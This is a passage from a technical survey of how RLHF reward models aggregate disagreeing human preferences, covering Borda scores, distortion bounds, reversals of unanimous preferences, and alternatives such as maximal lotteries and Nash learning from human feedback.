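Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided them into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned toward neither party or didn't answer (7%). They estimated each group's utility for an option from the share of the group that chose it.

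"Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed the Borda winner.

This example fits the pattern of a compromise that no group likes best, but it has limits. Respondents described their own plans rather than choosing an answer for everyone. The utilities are logarithms of shares, so the gap between options chosen by 2% and 4% of a group counts as much as the gap between 20% and 40%. The researchers also selected the question because the two rankings differ on it, and they report that the rankings agree on most questions, probably because the groups often answer alike.

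Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

### A minority with a great deal at stake

When the admissions assistant stops mentioning the Pell Grant, the learned reward has favoured the majority by giving too little weight to a minority's loss. This is the opposite of the failure in the summary example, where the reward favours the middle option because it gives too little weight to two users' enthusiasm.

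Suppose again that 80% of customers prefer the answer without the grant and 20% prefer the answer with it. If customers always choose the answer they prefer, the learned reward for leaving the grant out is higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. This difference is the same whether the low-income students lose 3 points or 300. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, it will omit the grant about 99.9% of the time after training with β = 0.2.

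Noise in the students' choices helps only when the majority cares very little. With η = 1 and a gain of 1 point each, the well-off students choose the omission 73% of the time. Those choices alone make up 58% of all comparisons, so the omission wins even if every low-income student chooses against it. If the well-off students gain only 0.3 points and the low-income students lose 3, the omission's share falls to 47%. The learned reward is then higher for mentioning the grant, as is average utility.

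Halpern and colleagues say that Borda selects the compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects. It does so in many elections with several moderate options, but the data contain too little information about how strongly people object to guarantee it. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90% prefer one answer by half a point, while the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5 points. That answer wins 56% of comparisons even though it lowers average utility by 0.6.

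Nor is the learned reward simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which majorities and average utility agree on every pair and the learned reward still differs from both:

| Share of users | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | **6** | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | **0.60** | 0.33 |

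The first output beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and its average utility is more than twice theirs. The second output is the favourite of only 30% of users, but it still has the highest Borda score because it beats the third by 90 to 10.

Giving less weight to extreme utilities isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Maximising the sum of utilities lets a small group with very strong feelings decide the outcome, and whether the group should decide depends on what those feelings are about.

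### Why no method can recover average utility from the comparisons

Changing the fitting procedure would not solve the problem in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example that has two outputs and two equally common types of user. The first output is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second output is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1.

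In both populations, half the users prefer the second output. Any method that ranks outputs using only these comparisons must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

The difficulty remains when choices are noisy. In the example with the offensive answer, 56% of comparisons favour the answer that lowers average utility by 0.6. A population in which everyone gains 0.24 from that answer would produce the same 56%. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the average choice probability would depend only on the average difference in utility, so pooled comparisons would reveal it. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so a straight line can work only over a limited range.

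Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger version for any continuous curve by adding indifferent people to a population. If everyone's utilities are multiplied by 100 and these people then make up only 1% of a larger population in which everyone else is indifferent, average utility is unchanged, but nearly all the comparisons become coin tosses. Larger multipliers, with proportionally smaller shares, bring the data arbitrarily close to pure coin tosses, whatever the original ranking was. Therefore, no fixed number of anonymous comparisons can guarantee a better-than-chance ranking.

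Pooled comparisons may not even show whether an output is anyone's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the following pair of populations to prove that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank that can work from pooled comparisons:

- One user ranks the outputs B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B.
- One user ranks the outputs A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A.

If users answer without noise, every pair splits one to one in both populations, even though A is nobody's favourite in the first and one user's favourite in the second. A developer therefore couldn't use the pooled data to tell the populations apart or to check the complaint that the chosen output is nobody's first choice.

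Comparisons also don't record whether the losing output was good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two judges, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that a majority accepted.

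The study is small, and the figure is little evidence about cultural divisions, the study's main subject. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted the same number at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The ratings do show that an answer that loses a comparison is often still acceptable, as with the medium answer on compound interest, which Ana rated 8.

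### What several answers from the same person would add

Linking answers from the same person removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose two outputs each win half of the comparisons between them. If everyone is indifferent, people asked the same question twice will contradict themselves half the time, whereas if they are split into two opposed camps, they will mostly repeat their first answer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, given assumptions about how utilities depend on an output's features. In other models, asking people to pick the best of three outputs achieves much the same.

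Shirali and colleagues show how to exactly recover the average utility when every type of user labels every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, the odds that a user prefers y to z are exp(u(y) − u(z)). Multiplying these odds across users gives the odds of a unanimous verdict for y rather than a unanimous verdict for z, which equal the exponential of the summed utility differences. The output more likely to win unanimously therefore has the higher total utility.

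In the summary example, all three users prefer medium to short 2.5% of the time and short to medium 6.9% of the time. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons, which matches the ranking by total utility, even though medium wins 50.3% of the pooled votes. Keeping only the unanimous comparisons discards more than nine tenths of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method in their direct class, meaning one that trains the policy without a separate reward model, must discard the disagreements to find the right average. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the models avoids discarding labels, but requires more training and storage.

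One experiment used Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and three simulated users who preferred long, short and mid-length texts respectively. A reward model trained on the users' pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs as their true average would. Training only on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. In this experiment, training on pooled labels still ranked most pairs correctly, and the training method affected accuracy more than the choice of labels did.

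Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that keeps the data anonymous. Their model gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and the distribution should be wide where people disagree. They tried it on a dataset in which some labels reflect how helpful an answer is and others how harmless it is, with no record of which labels are which. They then tested it on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one.

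An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. When the new model scored each answer by the low end of that answer's distribution, the figure fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The theorem above still applies, though. The method infers disagreement from anonymous data by assuming a particular form for the distributions, and the comparisons alone can't confirm that form.

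### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues use a measure called *distortion* to describe how bad the result can be when average utility can't be recovered exactly. It divides the highest average utility any available policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces, then takes the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that training always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 5 means that it may achieve only a fifth of that.

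Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same η for everyone. They call η the temperature, although a higher value makes choices less random. They first ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training selects the output with the highest Borda score.

If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

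η / (4σ(η) − 2)

when there are many outputs. For large η this is about η/2. The learned reward's distortion is at most the square of this number, and for large η it is at least about η.

| η | Best guarantee possible for any method | Upper bound for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The formula compares two slopes. For small differences in utility, the chance of preferring the better output rises at a rate of η/4. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by only σ(η) − ½. Their ratio measures how much more a small difference counts, per unit of utility, than the largest one. This factor appears twice in the proof for the learned reward, once in comparing the Borda winner with the average output and once in comparing the average output with the best one. It appears only once for Nash learning from human feedback, which works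 directly with the pairwise win rates and so achieves the best possible guarantee.

At η = 1, the learned reward delivers at least 85% of the highest possible average utility in any population. This guarantee weakens as η increases, because more consistent choices carry less information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. With noise-free rankings, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, meaning it can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible average utility.

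For a numerical example of the bad case behind the general limit, let η be 10, and suppose about 4.8% of users value one special output at 1 and every other output at 0. The other 95.2% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.01. Comparisons between any two outputs then split 50 to 50, so no method can find the special output except by luck. Its average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of any other output.

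The difference is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so calling it a fivefold loss makes it sound worse than it is. The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If everyone's utilities were 0.5 higher, the averages would be 0.548 and 0.510, and the ratio would fall to 1.07. Some people would prefer the supposedly distorted result, because the special output would give more than 95% of users nothing.

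A worst case also doesn't show how often such populations occur. The summary example, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, corresponds to η = 4, where the upper bound for the learned reward is 4.3, but its actual ratio is 1.33. The Pew questions and the experiment with simulated users suggest that the learned ranking usually agrees with average utility, although neither measured distortion.

The results are much worse when training has to keep the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three outputs, a, b and c. Most users value c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The reference model almost never produces c, so training can only shift probability between a and b.

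With η = 10 and a minority of one user in 5,000, b wins slightly more often against c than a does, because the minority's votes outweigh the majority's slight preference for a. If nearly all comparisons involve c, b gets the higher learned score. The policy then moves to b, even though almost every user prefers a and its average utility is 500 times as high (0.1 versus 0.0002). If the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η.

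This example requires a severe mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the model can produce. With these numbers, c must make up more than 99.99% of the outputs drawn for comparison, while the reference model almost never writes it. Developers would avoid such a mismatch by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions are identical. The only lower bound they know for RLHF in that case is about η, which comes from the setting without a constraint. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues still gives the same range for the unconstrained case, from about η to a multiple of η².

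## When a learned reward ranks outputs against everyone's preference

In the worst case that Gölz and colleagues construct for RLHF, training favours one output over another that almost every user prefers. A learned reward can even rank two outputs in the opposite order to every user's preference, which a weighted sum of the users' utilities never does if all the weights are positive.

An unrestricted reward model, which can give each output any score, does not rank outputs against everyone's preference if labelers compare all pairs equally often. If every user prefers y to z, then y has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher learned score.

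The guarantee depends on which pairs labelers compare. Suppose users rank four outputs as follows:

- 80% rank them w, y, z, v
- 10% rank them y, z, v, w
- 10% rank them v, w, y, z

Everyone prefers y to z. If labelers compare only three other pairs, then w beats y 90% of the time, w beats v 80% and z beats v 90%. The only Bradley–Terry scores that match these rates put z about 3 points above y.

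### Scores computed from features

Real reward models compute scores from features of the output. The simplest version is a *linear* reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If x is an output's list of features and θ the list of weights, the reward is

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Suppose a linear reward for the compound-interest drafts depends only on length, with the short, medium and long drafts at 0, 1 and 2. The reward then either rises or falls steadily with length, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point this out for any three outputs on a line in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Even if every user liked the medium draft best, the reward could not put it first.

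In that case, no user's ranking would fit the linear form, so the failure is not very surprising. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a more favourable situation, in which a linear reward can reproduce each user's ranking exactly. If every user's utility is linear, a weighted sum of them is linear too. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the sum's coefficients are the weighted average of the users' coefficients. A linear reward that respects every unanimous preference therefore exists, but training can fail to find it.

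### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues assume that every user ranks all the outputs without error. For each user and each pair in which that user prefers x to y, training adds a penalty ℓ(r(y) − r(x)), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) in the Bradley–Terry case. Training then chooses the θ with the lowest total penalty. They prove that, for some set of users and outputs, this procedure reverses a preference that every user shares. The theorem covers every ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. More data would not help, because the users have already ranked every output.

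The proof begins with three outputs, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. Suppose the majority is two thirds of users and we use the Bradley–Terry penalty. If the scores were unrestricted, the best fit would give the outputs evenly spaced scores of 0.94 for a, 0.47 for b and 0 for c.

A linear reward can match these scores with only one set of weights. Outputs a and b differ by one unit of the first feature and their scores differ by 0.47, so that feature's weight must be 0.47. Outputs b and c differ by one unit of each feature and their scores also differ by 0.47, so the second feature's weight must be zero.

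Now suppose the majority's utility is the sum of the two features, while the minority's is minus the first feature. We add a near-copy of each output: a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, 2ε), where ε is a small positive number. Both groups get ε more utility from c′ than from c. But if ε is small enough, the copies barely change the best weights, so moving from c to c′ lowers the learned reward by about 0.47ε. With ε = 0.01, the fitted weights are about 0.456 and 0.023, and the learned reward is 0.004 higher for c than for c′.

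(The published proof puts c′ at (−ε, δε) with δ below 1, and gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would make them prefer c. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a wrong value of θ that can be corrected. Weights of 1 and 2/δ, for example, give the required ranking.)

The pair c and c′ has little influence on the fit because it is only one of 15 pairs and its two scores are almost equal, so its penalty is close to log 2 whichever output scores higher. To rank the pair correctly, the second feature's weight would have to be more than half the first's, which would worsen the fit to the much larger gaps between the three groups of outputs. At ε = 0.1 the pair matters more, and the fit ranks c′ above c.

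An unrestricted fit preserves unanimous preferences because it must match every output's overall win rate. For each feature, a linear fit only has to make the prediction errors, each multiplied by the difference in that feature, add up to zero. This example has six outputs but only two such conditions.

### Whether the winner is also dominated

In this example, the reversed pair, c and c′, is at the bottom of the ranking. Output a still has the highest learned reward, and no other output dominates it, because it is the majority's favourite. A policy that maximised the reward would choose a whether or not that pair was in the right order. The theorem therefore proves only that a pair can be in the wrong order, not that the top-ranked output can be worse for everyone than another output.

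But the same method can produce a dominated winner. An example replaces the three copies with a single output a′ = (1.99, 1.02), which both groups like slightly better than a.

| Output | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −2 | 1.333 | **0.882** |
| a′ | 3.01 | −1.99 | **1.343** | 0.875 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.393 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

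The majority's favourite is a′ and the minority's is c. The learned reward selects a, which is nobody's favourite. Nor is a a compromise, because neither group prefers it to a′.

Each user loses only 0.01 here, but the loss can be larger if the data contain few outputs like the better one. Suppose labelers compare a hundred slightly different versions of each of a, b and c, along with one output at (1.5, 2). Both groups rate that output half a point above a. But it appears in so few of the comparisons that the learned weights are about 0.43 and 0.07, and the learned reward still scores it about 0.15 below a.

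### Majority preferences

The theorem also covers a second requirement, *pairwise majority consistency*. If the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking that a linear reward can produce, the learned reward should produce that ranking. The learned reward fails this requirement in the six-output example because the majority ranks c′ above c.

Even an unrestricted reward trained on equal comparisons can violate this requirement, though it cannot violate unanimity. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so the learned reward puts red first, although blue beats each of the others by 3 to 2. The reward still ranks red above green, as all five people do.

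This is not obviously a fault. If the three people who prefer blue to red barely care, while the other two strongly dislike blue, red has the higher total utility. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. Suppose two groups want a reward to point in different directions. Under majority consistency, the reward follows the first group entirely when that group has 51% of users and ignores it entirely at 49%, whereas an average of the two directions would hardly change.

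### A rule that enforces unanimity

One possible fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair of outputs, as many projects already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees majority consistency but not unanimity. If the ranking must come from a linear reward, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Without that restriction, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority votes they win, meets both requirements.

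Ge and colleagues therefore add unanimity as a constraint in a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. The rule considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Among the outputs that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins. It then keeps that output first, fills second place the same way, and continues down the list. In the six-output example it returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c and a still first. In the four-output example, it replaces a with a′.

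The rule has several costs:

- It may have to solve a separate linear program for each output it considers at each position. With 2,000 outputs, that could mean about two million programs.
- It needs to know which preferences are unanimous. If people sometimes choose against their own preferences, even a unanimous preference will not win every comparison.
- It can give two groups of users the same ranking when it handles them separately and a different ranking when it combines them.
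- It returns nothing if no linear reward can satisfy all the unanimous preferences at once, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out. Ge and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each user's ranking is linear.

The rule also doesn't account for how much users care. Whenever more than half of the users share a favourite, it puts that output first. In the earlier case where 55% of users like A best and everyone values C at 0.9, the rule selects A, just as the learned reward does. So the rule prevents a dominated output from winning, but it can also discard a compromise that is good for everyone.

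### Richer rewards and more balanced data

Unanimity can fail even when the reward is more flexible than a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree k in the features, while each user's utility remains linear. Two features, three users and k(k + 1) + 2 outputs are enough for a failure, which means 4 outputs for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10.

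Hollender and Kraiczy first work out the best scores for a set of outputs when the reward function is unrestricted. Then they choose the outputs' features so that a linear function gives exactly those scores and no other polynomial of the allowed degree does. This fixes the reward everywhere, so they can add a near-copy of one output that every user prefers to the original but the reward ranks lower. A longer construction proves the same result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

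These theorems show that a model of any fixed size fails on some set of outputs. If the outputs are fixed first, a large enough model can score each one independently, and the guarantee for unrestricted rewards holds again. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can normally produce any ranking of up to d + 1 outputs. With 768 features, this covers 769 outputs, far fewer than the prompt-answer pairs a reward model has to score.

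Disagreement between users contributes to the failure by limiting how large the weights can grow. When users disagree about a pair of outputs, giving the two very different scores incurs a large penalty for each user who prefers the lower-scored one. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget, and show that an explicit limit on the weights can cause the same failure with only one user. For example, if the user's weights are 0.1 and 1, and the outputs are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ) for a tiny δ, the user prefers the third output to the second. But if the learned weights must have a total length of 1, nearly all of that length goes to the first feature, because the first output differs so much from the others there. The learned reward then ranks the second output above the third.

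Changing the data can solve the problem for linear rewards. Subtracting one output's features from another's gives an arrow. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these arrows have equal length and point in all directions equally often, the learned reward agrees with every preference that all users share, even for outputs outside the data. The result also requires at least two users whose preferences point in different directions, and a convex, nondecreasing penalty that rises at zero.

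The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, the penalty from each user depends only on how large the learned weights are and how closely they point in that user's direction. If the weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, would reduce every user's penalty, so they could not have been the best fit. The best-fitting weights can still reverse a preference held by only a majority of users.

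A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the penalty. Covering all directions equally is harder, since it may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. If the lengths vary, the failure can return even when all directions are covered equally. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

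### How often it happens

Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that these failures are possible but do not measure them in trained models. Nasipuri and colleagues measure them using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate about. In each case, five people ranked four statements. The researchers took 500 questions at a time, turned each question and statement into 768 numbers with a standard text encoder, and fitted linear rewards to the rankings.

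| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack, with a penalty for linear errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The last two methods add a separate correction, or *slack*, to each output's linear reward. They keep all unanimous preferences and most majority ones, dropping enough majority preferences to remove any cycles. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that lets the rewards respect the preferences that were kept. But a new output has no slack, so only the linear part is useful after training. The third method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part. All the figures in the table are for the linear part alone.

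The overall error rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Across at most 3,000 pairs from 500 questions, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed about 17 unanimous preferences. Such reversals are uncommon, but not merely theoretical. The experiment probably understates the problem for new statements because it measures errors on the same rankings used for fitting. It also provides little evidence about reward models that adjust their features during training, as most large ones do.

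Unanimity is also much more common among five people than among thousands. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters most when the "users" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. Reversing a unanimous preference would then mean giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how closely a reward can match pooled comparisons as its features become more detailed. They split the reward's excess loss (how far its penalty exceeds the lowest possible) into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features that fail to distinguish between outputs. *Agreement cost* comes from comparisons that no set of scores can match, such as cycles.

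Their example has three outputs. By a two-thirds majority each time, voters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the features don't distinguish the first output from the third, those two must get equal scores, which cannot match a two-thirds majority. More detailed features remove this restriction, but no scores can match a cycle. With either set of features, the best reward gives all three outputs the same score, so the total loss is the same and the extra detail only turns embedding loss into agreement cost.

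In tests on joke ratings, sushi preferences and judgements of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they used more features. The sum of the two was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But if the model can use any function of its features, adding more can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because its function need not depend on them. The rise must therefore come from limits on the scoring function or on training. These tests don't count how often the learned reward reverses a unanimous preference, and a cycle needn't contain any such reversals.

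### The representative consumer

Economists faced a similar problem long before reward models existed. Many models of a whole economy replace its millions of buyers with one *representative consumer*, an imaginary person whose purchases match everyone's combined purchases. Economists may then be tempted to judge a policy by whether this consumer would be better off.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, cites a numerical example that Michael Jerison published in 1984. Two people receive fixed shares of total income, and a representative consumer's choices exactly match their combined purchases. Prices and total income differ between two situations. The representative consumer prefers the combined purchases in the first, while both people prefer what they themselves buy in the second. Total purchases don't show who gets what, so a model can predict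 them perfectly and still be wrong about whether people are better off.

*Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that if the distribution of income always maximises some social welfare function, total demand is that of a representative consumer who shares the planner's preferences. Total demand can also look like one person's choices when the distribution maximises no such function, but in that case the representative consumer may disagree with everyone. A reward model is in a similar position, since it fits people's choices without maximising a sum of their utilities.

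The disagreement can be large. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 2006) gives an example in which the price of a good doubles, and the actual consumers need 56% more income than the representative does to make up for it. But errors this large require a good that the representative buys more of when its price rises, which is rare. Jerison expects the errors in most macroeconomic models to be small.

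Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when a group's average utility is the utility of a possible member of the group. Suppose everyone receives the same outcome x, and a user of type a has utility V(x; a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. For any mixture of types, there should be a type whose utility equals the weighted average for every x. Under mild conditions on V, this is possible only if

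V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x).

This condition means users can differ only in how much weight they give to one shared component, f(x). It is stricter when each person receives a separate allocation, because utility must then be linear in the allocation, which rules out risk aversion.

Most utility functions that economists use fail these tests. For example, two equally weighted users might have constant relative risk aversion, which means that each one's attitude to proportional risks is the same at any level of reward. If their risk-aversion coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8, the coefficient for their average utility is 0.5 at a reward of 1 but about 0.24 at a reward of 100, so the average doesn't match the utility of any single user with constant relative risk aversion.

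When a representative exists, the aggregate optimum is that person's favourite output, even if no actual user has the same tastes. This is the case for linear utilities with several features, because the average of the users' weights describes a possible user. In the four-output example, this average user has weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and would choose a′, whereas training selects a dominated output.

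Jackson and Yariv require the utilities to match exactly, which is more than choosing an output requires. If each user's utility is minus the squared distance from an ideal point, the average equals the utility of a user at the mean ideal point, minus a constant. It fails their test only because of that constant, which doesn't change the ranking of outputs. If each user's utility is instead minus the square root of the distance, and the ideal points are 0 and 10, the average peaks at both points. It then differs by more than a constant from the utility of any possible user, which has only one peak. The average still respects every unanimous preference, so an aggregate can avoid choosing a dominated output without matching any possible user's utility.

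## Lotteries, blended policies and separate answers for each user

When a single output has to serve everyone, the one that maximises aggregate reward can be nobody's favourite. Language models don't have to give everyone the same output, since they sample their answers and can respond differently to different people.

### Drawing a user at random

The simplest lottery draws one user at random and sends everyone that user's favourite. For the two users with utilities (1, c, 0) and (0, c, 1) for A, C and B, this is the coin toss between A and B, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Both therefore prefer C when c is above 0.5 and the lottery when it is below. With n opposed users, the lottery gives each an expected utility of 1/n, and they all prefer C exactly when C has the highest equally weighted total.

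Groups of different sizes can disagree about the lottery. If 70% of users resemble the first user, the lottery is worth 0.7 to them and 0.3 to everyone else. If c is 0.6, the majority prefers the lottery to C and the minority prefers C.

A lottery can't give a higher total utility than the best single output, but it can spread utility more evenly while lowering the total only slightly. On the tenancy-law question, the short answer gives Ana 10 and Ben 1. A coin toss between the short and long answers gives Ana 5 and Ben 5.5 on average, so the total falls from 11 to 10.5.

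The lottery also gives users no reason to lie. A user's report matters only if the draw picks that user, and in that case naming their true favourite gives them the best result. However, the lottery does not take into account how much users like the compromise, so it still picks a user at random even when everyone values C at 0.9.

Barreto and colleagues reject two ways of serving a population that splits 51 to 49 between two responses. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while sampling the responses in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. On average, users get the response they prefer 51% of the time with the majority's choice and 50.02% with sampling, so sampling spreads the disappointment across all users without reducing it. With sampling, someone who asks a hundred questions will get their preferred kind of answer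 about fifty times, but someone who asks only once may not get it at all.

### Maximal lotteries

Another way to choose the probabilities is to hold votes between lotteries. The *margin* of y over z is the share of users who prefer y to z, minus the share who prefer z to y. Comparing two lotteries means drawing an output from each and averaging the margin over many draws. A *maximal lottery* has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and note that von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. Linear programming can find one.

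In Mishra's example, majority votes form a cycle in which output 1 beats output 2 by 10 percentage points, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40. For a three-way cycle like this, the lottery gives each output a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Output | Share of users who rank it first | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% |
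| 3 | 25% | 10% |

Against output 1, this lottery has a 0.4 probability of drawing output 2, which loses by 10 points, and a 0.1 probability of drawing output 3, which wins by 40. These cancel out, so the lottery ties with output 1 on average, as it does with outputs 2 and 3. Output 1 gets the most probability even though output 2 has more first-place rankings, because only output 3 beats output 1, and output 3 loses badly to output 2.

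If one output beats each of the others by majority vote, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the 51-to-49 case, the minority therefore never gets its preferred output. In the earlier case where three users with different favourites all rank C second, the lottery always selects C. A maximal lottery randomises only when no output beats all the others, so it doesn't give each group a share in proportion to its size.

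*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the maximal lottery partly because it is less sensitive to irrelevant options. In the paper's example of five people and three colours, the reward model ranks red above blue only because green is an option, though nobody ranks green first. The maximal lottery selects blue with or without green. Adding exact copies of an output doesn't change the other outputs' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

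A maximal lottery also never includes an output that everyone ranks below another, because moving that output's probability to the preferred one would produce a lottery that beats the original. But maximal lotteries don't account for how strongly users prefer one output to another. When two equal groups have opposite rankings of A, C and B, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal. That includes a coin toss between A and B when c is 0.9, even though both groups would prefer C.

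### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns this idea into a training method. Developers fit a preference model instead of a reward model. It predicts how often people prefer one output to another, so it can represent a cycle, which a single score per output cannot. Training then treats two policies as players in a game, where each produces an answer and its payoff is the predicted chance that people prefer that answer. The goal is a policy whose answers are predicted to be preferred at least half the time against any opponent. With a finite list of outputs and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, this policy is the maximal lottery.

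In practice the policy trains against versions of itself, and both players are penalised as usual for moving away from the reference model. The 2023 paper's algorithm starts each update from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities. The paper proves that the distance to the game's equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning's worst-case guarantee on average utility still holds with the penalty, whereas RLHF's gets much worse.

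*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids retraining the model. Its method samples N answers from the reference model, runs the preference model on all pairs, and computes an equilibrium over those answers alone. Solving this as a linear program takes time that grows roughly as N to the power 3.5. The paper's second algorithm replaces the linear program with a series of simple updates and has the same guarantee, up to a constant factor. Both algorithms need about N² comparisons for each prompt.

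Random answers can be a nuisance when people need consistency. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) therefore has the players move in turn. A *leader* commits to an answer, and a *follower* sees it and tries to produce one that more people prefer. Without a penalty, the leader gains nothing by randomising and picks the answer that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival.

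In Mishra's example, the leader picks output 2, which loses to output 1 by only 55 to 45. The follower replies with output 1 and, if asked to improve on that, output 3. These three drafts include every group's favourite, whereas independent draws from the maximal lottery would need about eleven drafts on average to include all three. In Pásztor and colleagues' tests on language models, the follower's answers beat those from RLHF and Nash learning, while the leader's were about as good as the Nash policy's. However, the follower has the advantage of seeing a draft first, and a user still has to look at several drafts and choose one.

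### Averaging rewards blends policies geometrically

Ordinary RLHF also produces a lottery, because the penalty for leaving the reference model keeps some probability on every output that model can produce. Suppose we trained a separate model on the utilities of user i alone. By the closed form given earlier, its best policy would be

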